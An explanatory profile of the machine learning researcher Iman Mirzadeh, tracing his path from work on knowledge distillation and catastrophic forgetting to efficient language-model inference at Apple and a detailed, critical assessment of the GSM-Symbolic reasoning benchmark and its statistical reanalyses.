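# Iman Mirzadeh: career and research, from continual learning to reasoning in language models

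## Who is Iman Mirzadeh, and how did he come to work at Apple?

Iman Mirzadeh is a machine learning researcher at Apple. Outside his field, he is known mainly for two studies that cast doubt on how well language models reason: *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), of which he is first author, and *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), where he shares first authorship with Parshin Shojaee. He came to that subject fairly late, after a doctorate on neural networks that lose old skills as they learn new ones and first papers at Apple on making large models more efficient to run.

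### Some basic terms

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a probability for each thing the photograph might show. Most of the steps multiply numbers by factors called weights and add up the results. A large network has billions of weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

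The smallest possible network has a single weight *w*, and its output is *w* times the input. Suppose the right output for the input 3 is 12. With *w* = 2 the network gives 6, and the loss, if measured as the squared error, is 36. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × 3 × (6 − 12) = −36, so increasing *w* slightly reduces the loss. A training step with a step size of 0.01 moves *w* to 2.36, which raises the output to 7.08 and lowers the loss to about 24.2. Many such steps bring *w* close to 4. If a second task then requires an output of 6 for the same input, training moves *w* back towards 2, and the network gets the first task wrong again. Real networks have far more weights, but they also store old and new skills in the same ones, which is roughly the problem Mirzadeh worked on as a student.

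A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It gives a probability to every piece that might come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next piece. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. To produce text, a program picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Much of Mirzadeh's later work is about how far a good score is evidence of reasoning.

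### From Tehran to Washington State

According to the CV on his website, Mirzadeh placed in the top 0.3 percent of 291,956 candidates in the 2013 national university entrance exam. He began a degree in information technology engineering at the University of Tehran that August and finished it in March 2018. For his thesis, he designed and built a question answering system based on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The project won a 2017 award for the best bachelor's thesis project in the university's cognitive science field. While still a student, he joined Sokhan AI in August 2017 and spent a year there as a machine learning engineer and technical lead, working on software for understanding language in context.

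In August 2018, Mirzadeh moved to Washington State University, which had given him a fellowship for its doctoral program in computer science. He earned a master's degree in December 2020 with a thesis on knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. He completed his doctorate in August 2022 with a dissertation titled *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Continual learning means training one network on a sequence of tasks, and catastrophic forgetting is the sharp drop in its performance on earlier tasks. Mirzadeh tried to explain that drop as well as reduce it, because he thought the field still understood it poorly.

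Washington State University and Mirzadeh differ slightly on who supervised him. The university names two advisors, Hassan Ghasemzadeh and Diane Cook, with Janardhan Rao Doppa and Yan Yan as the other committee members. Mirzadeh's homepage mentions only Ghasemzadeh, in whose laboratory he worked. This may be because he published mostly with Ghasemzadeh, who is a co-author of most of the papers on *Seyed-Iman Mirzadeh*, a page of the computer science bibliography dblp that runs to April 2024. Cook is a co-author of none. The university's list is the better source for his formal advisors, and the homepage probably reflects whom he worked with day to day.

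Several of the papers with Ghasemzadeh are about wearable and health sensors, and have little to do with the work that later made Mirzadeh known. They cover recognizing what a person is doing, telling how someone is lying in bed, estimating the time between heartbeats, and coping when a sensor fails. A 2020 paper by Mirzadeh and Ghasemzadeh alone is about running machine learning models on devices with limited energy. A group with these interests has good reason to want small, energy-efficient networks, so the early work on distillation fits with the group's other research, and the later work on efficiency at Apple looks less like a change of direction.

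Mirzadeh's honors from these years were respectable but mostly minor. In 2020, one of his papers was runner-up for best paper at a workshop on continual learning at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, ranked him among the top 8 percent of its reviewers. He also lists himself in the top 2 percent of contributors to Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. Stronger recognition from other researchers came after he joined Apple, when ICLR, another of the main conferences, chose *ReLU Strikes Back* for an oral presentation in 2024, placing it in the top 1.2 percent. That paper is about efficiency, not the limits of reasoning.

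### The link through DeepMind

Machine learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior person who guided it last. Groups don't always follow this custom, but reading several author lists with it in mind gives a fair picture of who worked with whom.

Mehrdad Farajtabar's name appears throughout Mirzadeh's lists, from beginning to end. According to The Org's *Mehrdad Farajtabar*, a profile on a site that collects information about company staff, Farajtabar has two degrees from Sharif University of Technology and a doctorate from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Theаprofile says he started as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in September 2018, which was a month after Mirzadeh arrived at Washington State. By February 2019 the two had released a preprint together. dblp's *Mehrdad Farajtabar* lists its authors as Mirzadeh, Farajtabar,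 Ang Li and Ghasemzadeh. The preprint is the first version of *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, which the AAAI conference published in 2020 with two more authors. Mirzadeh does not explain on his CV or homepage how he came to write with someone at DeepMind as a first-year doctoral student.

Mirzadeh and his collaborators then studied forgetting. Razvan Pascanu, a second DeepMind research scientist, joined them for *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) and *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2021). Ghasemzadeh is the last author of both. By the time Mirzadeh became an intern at DeepMind in August 2021, he had been publishing with its researchers for two and a half years. Farajtabar hosted the internship, which was remote and lasted until December. It covered continual learning, multitask learning (where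 one network learns several tasks at once), and meta-learning (where a system learns how to learn).

The order of authors changed during those months. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, a preprint from October 2021, lists Farajtabar last and includes Pascanu but not Ghasemzadeh. The same is true of a February 2022 follow-up on how a network's architecture affects forgetting. Mirzadeh kept contributing to Ghasemzadeh's sensor papers, three of which came out in 2022, but Farajtabar seems to have been the senior collaborator on Mirzadeh's main line of research by then.

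### Apple

Mirzadeh finished his doctorate in August 2022 and started at Apple in May 2023. His CV has no entry for the nine months between. Farajtabar left DeepMind in August 2022 to become a research scientist and team lead at Apple, according to his profile on The Org. That third-party profile could have the month wrong, but dblp lists a March 2023 preprint that Farajtabar wrote with a group of Apple researchers, so he was very probably at Apple before Mirzadeh.

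Mirzadeh gives the date of his move to Apple but doesn't say how it happened. Farajtabar may well have brought him in, though the evidence is circumstantial. Farajtabar had hosted the internship and was already at Apple. He is also the last author of *ReLU Strikes Back*, the first paper Mirzadeh led there, which came out as a preprint five months after Mirzadeh started.

At Apple, Mirzadeh also worked regularly with Keivan Alizadeh, listed in some papers as Keivan Alizadeh-Vahid. Alizadeh had co-written a paper on compressing neural networks that Apple presented in April 2022, a year before Mirzadeh arrived (Apple, 2022). He had also co-written a 2017 paper on recommendation systems with Farajtabar. Mirzadeh is first author and Alizadeh second on *ReLU Strikes Back* and *GSM-Symbolic*. Their order is reversed on *LLM in a flash*, a study of running language models on devices with little memory.

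Samy Bengio is the best-known researcher on the two reasoning studies. *Samy Bengio*, a staff page at EPFL, the Swiss university where he is an adjunct professor, lists him as a senior director of machine learning research at Apple since 2021. Before that he led part of Google Brain, a research team at Google. Reuters' *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings* (2021) reported that he left after Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had led its research on AI ethics and whom he had supported. Two people whom Reuters did not name said Apple intended him to lead a new research unit under John Giannandrea, then its head of AI. In December 2025 Apple named the engineer Amar Subramanya as Giannandrea's successor, as Smith reported in *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran* (2025). MacRumors reported Giannandrea's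 departure the following April in *Apple's AI Chief John Giannandrea Departs This Week* (2026).

Bengio is not an author on the efficiency papers. He first appears with Mirzadeh on *GSM-Symbolic*, when the work turned to reasoning. The author lists do not show whether he prompted that turn or joined work that Mirzadeh and Farajtabar had already begun. They also do not show whether Mirzadeh reports to him. On his CV, Mirzadeh places himself only in AIML, Apple's division for AI and machine learning.

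The table follows these five collaborators through eight of the main papers, with the year in which a conference published each.

| Paper | Year | Ghasemzadeh | Farajtabar | Pascanu | Alizadeh | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* | 2020 | yes | yes | | | |
| *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes* | 2020 | yes | yes | yes | | |
| *Linear Mode Connectivity* | 2021 | yes | yes | yes | | |
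| *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* | 2022 | | yes | yes | | |
| *ReLU Strikes Back* | 2024 | | yes | | yes | |
| *LLM in a flash* | 2024 | | yes | | yes | |
| *GSM-Symbolic* | 2025 | | yes | | yes | yes |
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | 2025 | | yes | | yes | yes |

Two other co-authors on the reasoning studies were not permanent Apple staff. Apple's *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2025* (2025) lists Hooman Shahrokhi, third author on *GSM-Symbolic*, under Washington State University, Mirzadeh's old university. Shojaee worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* during an internship at Apple (Apple, 2026). Mirzadeh had been an intern himself four years earlier, when he wrote a first-author paper with Farajtabar as senior author.

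Mirzadeh helped organize that workshop, held in July 2025, and gave a talk on reasoning and intelligence in language models. 9to5Mac reported the release of eight recorded talks, including his, seven months later, and heise online's *Apple's AI Workshop Collection on Video* recommended his.

His job title is "Senior Machine Learning Researcher" on his CV and "Senior ML Research Engineer" on his homepage. Both pages list *The Illusion of Thinking* as a NeurIPS 2025 paper, so neither is years out of date. Apple captions him on the workshop page as "Apple ML researcher", which fits either title. On his CV he gives his research focus as intelligence and reasoning in frontier models, and on his homepage he adds running language models efficiently.

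The latest dated evidence that he works at Apple is from April 2026. Apple's *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026* (2026), the company's program for a conference in Rio de Janeiro, lists him as a co-author of a paper on loss of plasticity, the tendency of a network to become worse at learning new things the longer it trains. The program gives the institutions of outside authors and notes that one former employee did the work while at Apple, but Mirzadeh's name has no such mark. Alizadeh and Farajtabar are again among his co-authors, and the subject is close to that of his doctorate. He has no paper in Apple's *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026* (2026), the program for July, in which Farajtabar and Bengio both appear. Researchers often skip a conference, so this is poor evidence that he has left.

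## What did he work on before reasoning?

Mirzadeh's main papers before he turned to reasoning date from 2019 to 2024 and use networks that are small by today's standards.

### Small students and large teachers

A trained classifier gives one score to each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a large network, the teacher, looks at a photograph of a cat and gives 5 to cat, 2 to dog and 0 to truck. Softmax makes that about 95 percent for cat and 5 percent for dog, with less than 1 percent for truck. Dividing the scores by 4 beforehand gives a softer 57, 27 and 16 percent. The softer numbers carry the information that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck, which the bare label "cat" lacks. Knowledge distillation passes that information to a small network, the student, through a loss with two parts:

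student loss = (1 − λ) × H + λ × τ² × KL

H is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigned to the right answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the softened probabilities of the student and the teacher. The temperature τ (4 in the example) divides the scores, and λ sets how much weight the teacher's probabilities get.

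In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found that a more accurate teacher network produces a better student network only up to a point. They trained a student with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across an image) to imitate teachers with four, six, eight and ten. The larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher grew. Their explanation is that a larger teacher makes fewer mistakes but is harder for a tiny network to imitate. It also assigns higher probabilities to its answers, so its output is closer to the bare label.

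To fix this, they trained a middle-sized network, the assistant, from the teacher, and then trained the student from the assistant alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two-layer student reached 70.16 percent accuracy without distillation, 72.57 percent when trained from the ten-layer teacher, and 73.51 percent when trained from a four-layer assistant. Four layers worked better than six, the midpoint in size, apparently because a four-layer network's accuracy is closer to halfway between the student's and the teacher's.

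The gain from the assistant is under one point, and each figure is the best test score from 120 trials with different settings, so luck may account for some of it. The assistant helped in all five combinations of network and dataset that they tried, which is more persuasive. Other researchers applied the idea to flexible networks in *Inplace knowledge distillation with teacher assistant* (2021), which compared the assistant to a schoolteacher who learns from a professor and then teaches children. *A Survey on Recent Teacher-student Learning Studies* (2023) judged the method a good solution, but noted that longer chains of assistants, which work better still, take more time and space.

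### Why networks forget

Most methods for reducing catastrophic forgetting add something to training, such as a store of old examples. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues instead studied ordinary training settings, starting from a short piece of calculus.

Let *w*₁ be the weights after the first task, *w*₂ the weights after the second, and *L*₁ the loss on the first task. Forgetting is the rise in that loss, *F* = *L*₁(*w*₂) − *L*₁(*w*₁). Close to *w*₁, a Taylor expansion approximates the rise as the slope times the move, plus half the curvature times the square of the move. Training on the first task stopped near the bottom of a valley, where the slope is about zero, so only the curvature term remains. In a network with many weights the curvature differs by direction, and a matrix *H*, the Hessian, records it. Putting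 the largest curvature, λ, in place of the whole matrix gives an upper limit (this λ has nothing to do with the one in distillation):

*F* ≈ ½ Δ*w*ᵀ*H*Δ*w* ≤ ½ λ ‖Δ*w*‖²

Here Δ*w* is the move from *w*₁ to *w*₂ and ‖Δ*w*‖ is its length.

In the one-weight network described earlier, the loss on the first task is (3*w* − 12)², which is lowest at *w* = 4 and has a curvature of 18. If the second task moves *w* to 2, the bound is ½ × 18 × 2² = 36. The actual loss at *w* = 2 is also 36, because there is only one direction to move in and the loss is an exact parabola. If the network had a second weight with a curvature of 1, a move of 2 along that weight would raise the loss by only 2, but the bound would still be 36. Large networks have many directions, most with low curvature, so the bound is usually loose, as the paper acknowledges. The bound also relies on the loss staying close to a parabola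 over the whole move.

Even so, it points to two ways of forgetting less, which are to finish the first task in a wide, shallow valley and to move less afterwards. The paper favours three settings for this:

- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training;
- small batches of examples;
- a large step size at first, reduced after each task.

Large steps tend to carry training out of narrow valleys, but they also move the weights further, so the steps have to shrink once the network has learned a task it could forget. Mirzadeh and his co-authors preferred plain gradient descent to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. They called training with these settings "stable" and training without them "plastic", and tried all four combinations of stable and plastic training on two tasks from Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed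 way. The table below gives the bound calculated from the measured curvature and distance.

| First task | Second task | Forgetting | Largest curvature | Distance moved | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 1.61 | 2.19 | 73.1 | 5,900 |
| stable | plastic | 4.77 | 2.21 | 174.4 | 33,600 |
| plastic | stable | 12.45 | 7.72 | 74.7 | 21,500 |
| plastic | plastic | 19.37 | 7.73 | 178.4 | 123,000 |

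The bound is thousands of times too large to predict how much a network forgets, and it puts the two middle rows in the wrong order. A wide valley on the first task protected the network much better than moving the weights only a short distance on the second. The bound did rise and fall with forgetting across a larger set of training runs, so it is a reasonable guide to what affects forgetting.

Stable training ended with an average accuracy of 59.9 percent over all tasks on Split CIFAR-100, which divides photographs of 100 classes into 20 tasks of five classes each. Ordinary training reached 40.4 percent, and the best of three specialized methods reached 50.7 percent. The same network reached 64.8 percent when it learned all the tasks together.

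That comparison slightly favors stable training, since the rival methods ran without its settings. The paper's appendix applies the same settings to them on Rotated MNIST, where each task rotates the digits by a different angle. Experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into training, rose from 69.2 to 78.2 percent, while stable training alone scored 70.8. This suggests that the settings matter about as much as the method, so a fair comparison has to hold them equal. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) makes a similar argument. It compares five standard methods while varying how much of the network can be trained, and argues that many published rankings may hold only for the regime that produced them.

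#### Joint and sequential training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) showed that a network can move further from its old weights and still forget less, although the bound alone would suggest the opposite. They trained a network on one task, then continued from those weights in two ways. Training on the second task alone produced a network that did badly on the first task, while training on both tasks together produced one that did well on both. When they extended this to five tasks, the jointly trained network ended up further from the first task's weights than the sequentially trained one, but had forgotten far less.

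The loss along the straight line from A distinguished the good solution, C, from the bad one, B, while distance did not. The researchers mixed the weights at the two ends of each line in changing proportions and measured the first task's loss. It stayed low from A to C but climbed from A to B. The second task's loss also stayed low between B and C. Two solutions joined by a straight line of low loss are said to have linear mode connectivity, which here depends on both routes starting from A. It also depends on the tasks sharing some structure. When the researchers destroyed that structure, they could no longer find a joint solution connected to A in this way.

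Part of the explanation is that joint training moves the weights in directions where the first task's loss is nearly flat. But this is not enough to prevent forgetting. With 20 passes through the data instead of five, sequential training also started in flat directions, yet the network still forgot, probably because the curvature changed further along the path. The bound misses this change because it uses only the curvature at A.

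The paper turns the finding into a training method called Mode Connectivity SGD. For each new task, the method first trains normally to get a solution like B. It then searches for weights that have a low-loss straight line to B, measured on the new task, and another to the previous combined solution, measured on the old tasks. It checks the loss at a few evenly spaced points on each line. It keeps one example per class from each old task to estimate the loss on those tasks.

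After 20 tasks on Rotated MNIST, the method's average accuracy was 82.3 percent, compared with 70.8 for stable training, 69.2 for experience replay with a store of the same size, and 89.8 for joint training. On Split CIFAR-100 it reached 63.3 percent, compared with 59.9 for stable training. Unlike stable training, the method needs stored examples from old tasks.

*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) used the observation separately from the method, to explain why replay works. Its explanation is that if a good joint solution lies in the same low-loss region as the old weights, a few stored examples may be enough to keep training inside that region.

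#### Width and architecture

Mirzadeh's internship at DeepMind led to two papers on network architecture. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues widened a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer. On Rotated MNIST, average forgetting (the drop from each task's best accuracy to its final accuracy) fell from 36.9 to 26.7 points. Adding layers did not reduce forgetting.

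Other researchers have found less of an effect. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) had already tested three families of image networks and found that forgetting hardly depended on width. Later, *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) examined one proposed explanation for the benefit of width, that the weights of very wide networks barely change during training, so the networks behave almost like linear models. It concluded that the networks people use in practice are not wide enough for this to reduce forgetting. The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Mirzadeh's networks made five passes through each task's data, while Ramasesh's made 30 and fitted their training data perfectly. Width probably does reduce forgetting under the conditions Mirzadeh tested, but it does not always do so.

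*Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022) compared common network designs on Split CIFAR-100. After the last task, a simple convolutional network with 0.3 million weights had an average accuracy of 62.2 percent, while ResNet-18, a standard image network with 11.2 million, had 45.0. Both had learned each new task about equally well, with accuracies of 74.1 and 74.9 percent straight after training, but ResNet-18 forgot more of what it had learned. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the gap nearly closed because the bigger designs learned each new task much better.

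This paper remained a preprint, but the question is still open. *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (2026) studies it again, more mathematically.

### Cheaper language models at Apple

Distillation makes the network itself smaller. At Apple, Mirzadeh left the model large and looked for work it could skip.

Every layer of a typical language model contains a feed-forward block. The block multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies the outputs by a second matrix. ReLU, one of the simplest activation functions, changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Each of its outputs multiplies one row of the second matrix. If the outputs are 0, 3, 0 and 0.5, only the second and fourth rows affect the result, so the program can ignore the other two. In the 6.7-billion-weight version of OPT,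 an open model that uses ReLU, about 97 percent of these outputs are zero.

By 2023 most new models used smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, which developers preferred for slightly better accuracy but which almost never give an exact zero. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues argued that the gain in accuracy did not justify losing the zeros. They trained a 1.3-billion-weight model from scratch with each function, on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), and found little difference in accuracy.

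They then converted existing models by swapping in ReLU and training a little longer. In Falcon 7B, the swap raised the share of zeros entering the second matrix from 1 to 94 percent and cut the work from 6.6 to 4.1 billion operations per token. Placing more ReLUs elsewhere in each layer reduced it to 2.2 billion, a third of the original. Average accuracy over nine tests fell from 66.8 to 64.8 percent, a modest but not negligible loss that they expect further training to narrow. How much faster the model runs with fewer operations depends on the machine, though skipping whole rows suits hardware better than skipping scattered weights.

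Zeros save memory traffic as well, and *LLM in a flash* builds on this. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes, more working memory than most phones have. Flash storage holds far more but is much slower to read, especially in small pieces. Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *LLM in a flash*, kept the full model in flash and only about half of it in working memory, and combined several techniques:

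1. The attention weights, about a third of the model, stay in working memory all the time.
2. In each feed-forward block, a small extra network predicts which middle numbers will be nonzero, and the program fetches only the weights for those.
3. The program keeps the weights that the last few tokens needed, since the next token will probably need many of the same ones.
4. Flash storage holds the matching column of the first matrix and row of the second side by side, so one larger read fetches both.

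For OPT with 6.7 billion weights, these steps reduced the data read from flash for each token from 13.4 gigabytes to about 0.2. The time per token fell from 3,182 to 669 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and from 2,218 to 84 on a graphics card.

The baseline in those comparisons is very slow because it reloads the entire model for every token. A more sensible baseline keeps half the model in memory and reloads the rest. The method still ran Falcon 7B about 2.8 times as fast as that on the processor (706 milliseconds instead of 1,947). The tests covered one text at a time. The paper also reports that total energy use was higher than for an ordinary dense model of similar size, which is a drawback for battery-powered devices.

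A more recent paper, *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), describes a design meant to reduce energy use. The flash memory that stores the weights also does some of the arithmetic, so fewer weights have to be moved. The paper's hardware model predicts energy savings of 2.7 times for short texts and 6.8 times for long ones.

ReLU did not become the default, even in Mirzadeh's next project. *OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, introduced a family of open Apple models with 270 million to 3 billion weights. The 1.1-billion-weight version scored 2.36 points higher than OLMo, a similar open model, on one set of tests after training on half as many tokens. The OpenELM models use SwiGLU, a relative of SiLU, in their feed-forward blocks, so these blocks don't produce the many zeros that both efficiency papers rely on.

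## What did GSM-Symbolic test, and do its conclusions hold?

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, usually in several steps. By 2024 the best models solved about 95 percent of the 1,319 test problems, and many researchers used the score to measure mathematical reasoning.

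That score can mislead because the problems and answers are public and may have ended up in the text that models train on. This data contamination can raise a score without any gain in ability. The problems are also fixed, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model would still be right with other numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to get around both difficulties by turning GSM8K problems into templates that produce new versions.

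### How a problem becomes a template

The researchers picked 100 test problems at random. One is about Sophie, who has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the model has to work out that the tube held 14 balls. Making the template took four steps:

1. They replaced Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with variables.
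2. They gave each variable a list or range of allowed values, such as "nephew", "cousin" or "brother" for the relative and 5 to 100 for the blocks.
3. They added conditions that keep the problem solvable. Here the four kinds of toy have to add up to the total. Other templates need numbers that divide evenly.
4. They rewrote the solution with the same variables, so that a program can work out the right answer to every new version.

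The program then generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, arranged in 50 sets that each contained one version of every template. The researchers reviewed ten versions of each template, and reviewed again any problem that fewer than two models got right. They tested 25 models: 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights and four closed models from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight worked examples followed by the problem.

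A simpler, invented problem shows the main kinds of change.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya bakes 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon. She sells 30. How many are left? | 12 |
| New name | Omar bakes 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon. He sells 30. How many are left? | 12 |
| New numbers | Maya bakes 37 rolls in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. She sells 58. How many are left? | 24 |
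| Irrelevant statement | Maya bakes 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon, six of which are a little darker than the rest. She sells 30. How many are left? | 12 |

The calculation is the same in every row. A model that also subtracts the six darker rolls answers 6. Problems like the one in the last row make up a separate set, GSM-NoOp ("NoOp" is short for "no operation"). For other sets, the researchers removed a clause from each problem or added one or two. For example, a problem about the price of a phone call gained a second price cut after 25 minutes and then a discount on bills over $10.

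### What the models scored

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model, and o1-preview, the strongest model in the study. OpenAI trained o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to write out a long chain of steps before answering. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Problems | Gemma2-9b-it | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 original problems | 87.0 | 96.0 |
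| New names only | 88.6 | not reported |
| New numbers only | 83.1 | not reported |
| New names and numbers | 79.1 | 92.7 |
| New names and numbers, one clause fewer | 84.4 | 93.6 |
| New names and numbers, one clause more | 68.1 | 95.4 |
| New names and numbers, two clauses more | 41.8 | 94.0 |
| Irrelevant statement (GSM-NoOp) | 22.3 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names did not lower average scores. Mirzadeh and his co-authors reported the effects of changing names and numbers separately for six open models, and five scored slightly higher with new names than on the original problems. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a claim that changing names can alter results by about 10 percent. One would expect roughly that gap between a model's best and worst sets of problems, and readers could easily mistake it for a fall in the average.

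Changing only the numbers in the questions lowered the scores of four of the six models. Phi-3-medium stayed at 89.0 percent and Llama3-8b-instruct rose from 74.0 to 75.5. Changing names and numbers together usually lowered scores more, but it had little effect on the strongest models. GPT-4o fell from 95.0 to 94.9, and o1-mini rose from 93.0 to 94.5. The paper's statement that all models do worse on the new versions is therefore too strong.

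Adding clauses to the problems sharply lowered Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy but did not lower o1-preview's. Longer problems are harder for anyone, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a model cannot reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on how fast accuracy dropped, since it seemed to fall faster than the number of steps grew. But they also note that one extra clause does not always mean one extra step, which makes the rate of decline hard to interpret.

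Mirzadeh and his colleagues also trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. It became slightly better at such problems but worse at problems with two extra clauses. They suggested from this that more training data would not improve reasoning. One small model is weak evidence for that, especially since o1-preview had already solved 94 percent of the problems with two extra clauses. They think its lead over other models may come from better training.

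Adding irrelevant statements to problems lowered every model's score. Compared with the full GSM8K test, the drop ranged from 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview to 65.7 for Phi-3-mini. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8b both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

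To explain these measurements, the researchers hypothesize that models match a problem to similar ones in their training data and copy the steps, without formal reasoning. They did not examine the models' internal workings or their training data. Contamination, where the original problems appear in the training data, would also make those problems look easier than the new ones, but it would reveal little about how a model solves a problem it has never seen. Gemma2-9b-it still got 79 percent of the new versions right, which it could not have done just by remembering answers.

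### Noise and larger numbers

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published by ICLR Blogposts, is the most detailed early criticism. It begins with the variation in scores between problem sets, which Mirzadeh and his co-authors found striking because the reasoning steps never change. If a model has a 79 percent chance of getting any problem right, its scores on sets of 100 problems will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 4.1 points. The standard deviation for Gemma2-9b-it was 3.0 points, less than this simple calculation predicts.

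Harder arithmetic cannot explain all the variation in scores, because the same model's scores also varied when only the names changed, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The model does seem somewhat sensitive to irrelevant wording, but the effect is small and mostly cancels out in the average.

Mirzadeh and his co-authors also tested the drop in average scores by comparing the 50 new scores with the original score, and found a statistically significant difference for most models. Their test treats the original score as exact, but that score comes from only 100 problems. A model that gets 87 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 79 to 92 percent. The ICLR Blogposts analysis allowed for this uncertainty and found only three of the 25 models significantly worse on the new versions. One of the three, Gemma-7b, may be there because of a clerical error. The GSM-Symbolic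 results table gives Gemma-7b and the related model Gemma-7b-it the same score on the new versions, 25.6 percent, with the same standard deviation, although they scored 50 and 33 percent respectively on the originals.

The reanalysis is probably too cautious, though, because it treats the original and new problems as unrelated. Each new problem is a version of an old one, and a comparison within templates can detect smaller drops. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) made this comparison in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant difference, before any correction for testing multiple models.

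Part of that difference comes from larger numbers. Sophie's template allows 85 to 200 bouncy balls and a total of 100 to 500 toys, so it could never produce the original problem, which has 14 balls and 62 toys. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic errors, which most people would not count as failures of reasoning.

Mirzadeh and his co-authors had anticipated this and checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out in its answers. They found 98.9 percent correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. For a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of getting them all right from about 95.7 to 93.4 percent. Arithmetic would then account for roughly two of the eight percentage points this model lost.

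For other models it matters more. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new problems are larger overall, and once they allowed for this, the difference remained significant in only four of the eight models. They also had the models write a short Python program to do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop then disappeared, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly but made arithmetic errors.

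For two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training, the explanation Mirzadeh and his co-authors had proposed for language models in general. The evidence from changed names and numbers therefore supports the claim that some small models from 2024 did worse on new versions of familiar problems, for several different reasons. This is much narrower than the claim that made the study famous.

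### Irrelevant statements

The GSM-NoOp result holds up much better statistically. In the ICLR Blogposts analysis, all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp. The disagreement is about what the drop means.

One of the study's own experiments complicates the pattern-matching explanation. Mirzadeh and his co-authors replaced the eight standard examples in the prompt with eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant statement, so a model only had to copy the steps. Phi-3-medium barely improved, from 29.4 to 30.2 percent, and Llama3-8b-instruct went from 18.6 to 19.6 percent. But two much weaker models improved far more. Gemma2b rose from 4.7 to 48.3 percent and Mistral-7b from 16.2 to 62.5 percent.

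The researchers call this notable but do not explain it. Perhaps the weaker models copied the examples, while the stronger ones used the extra statement in their solutions. If so, the stronger models failed because they did not follow the pattern in the examples, although they may have been following one from their training.

Another objection is that models treat questions as sincere, and that a warning is enough to correct this. According to Learning Library's *Flaws in Apple's AI Reasoning Benchmark*, a video transcript, the blogger Andrew Mayne ("Andrew M" in the transcript) tested this by adding a line at the top of the prompt saying that the question might contain something odd. Performance reportedly improved by 90 percent. The speaker doesn't say which model Mayne used, how many problems he tried or what the 90 percent refers to, so the figure is weak evidence.

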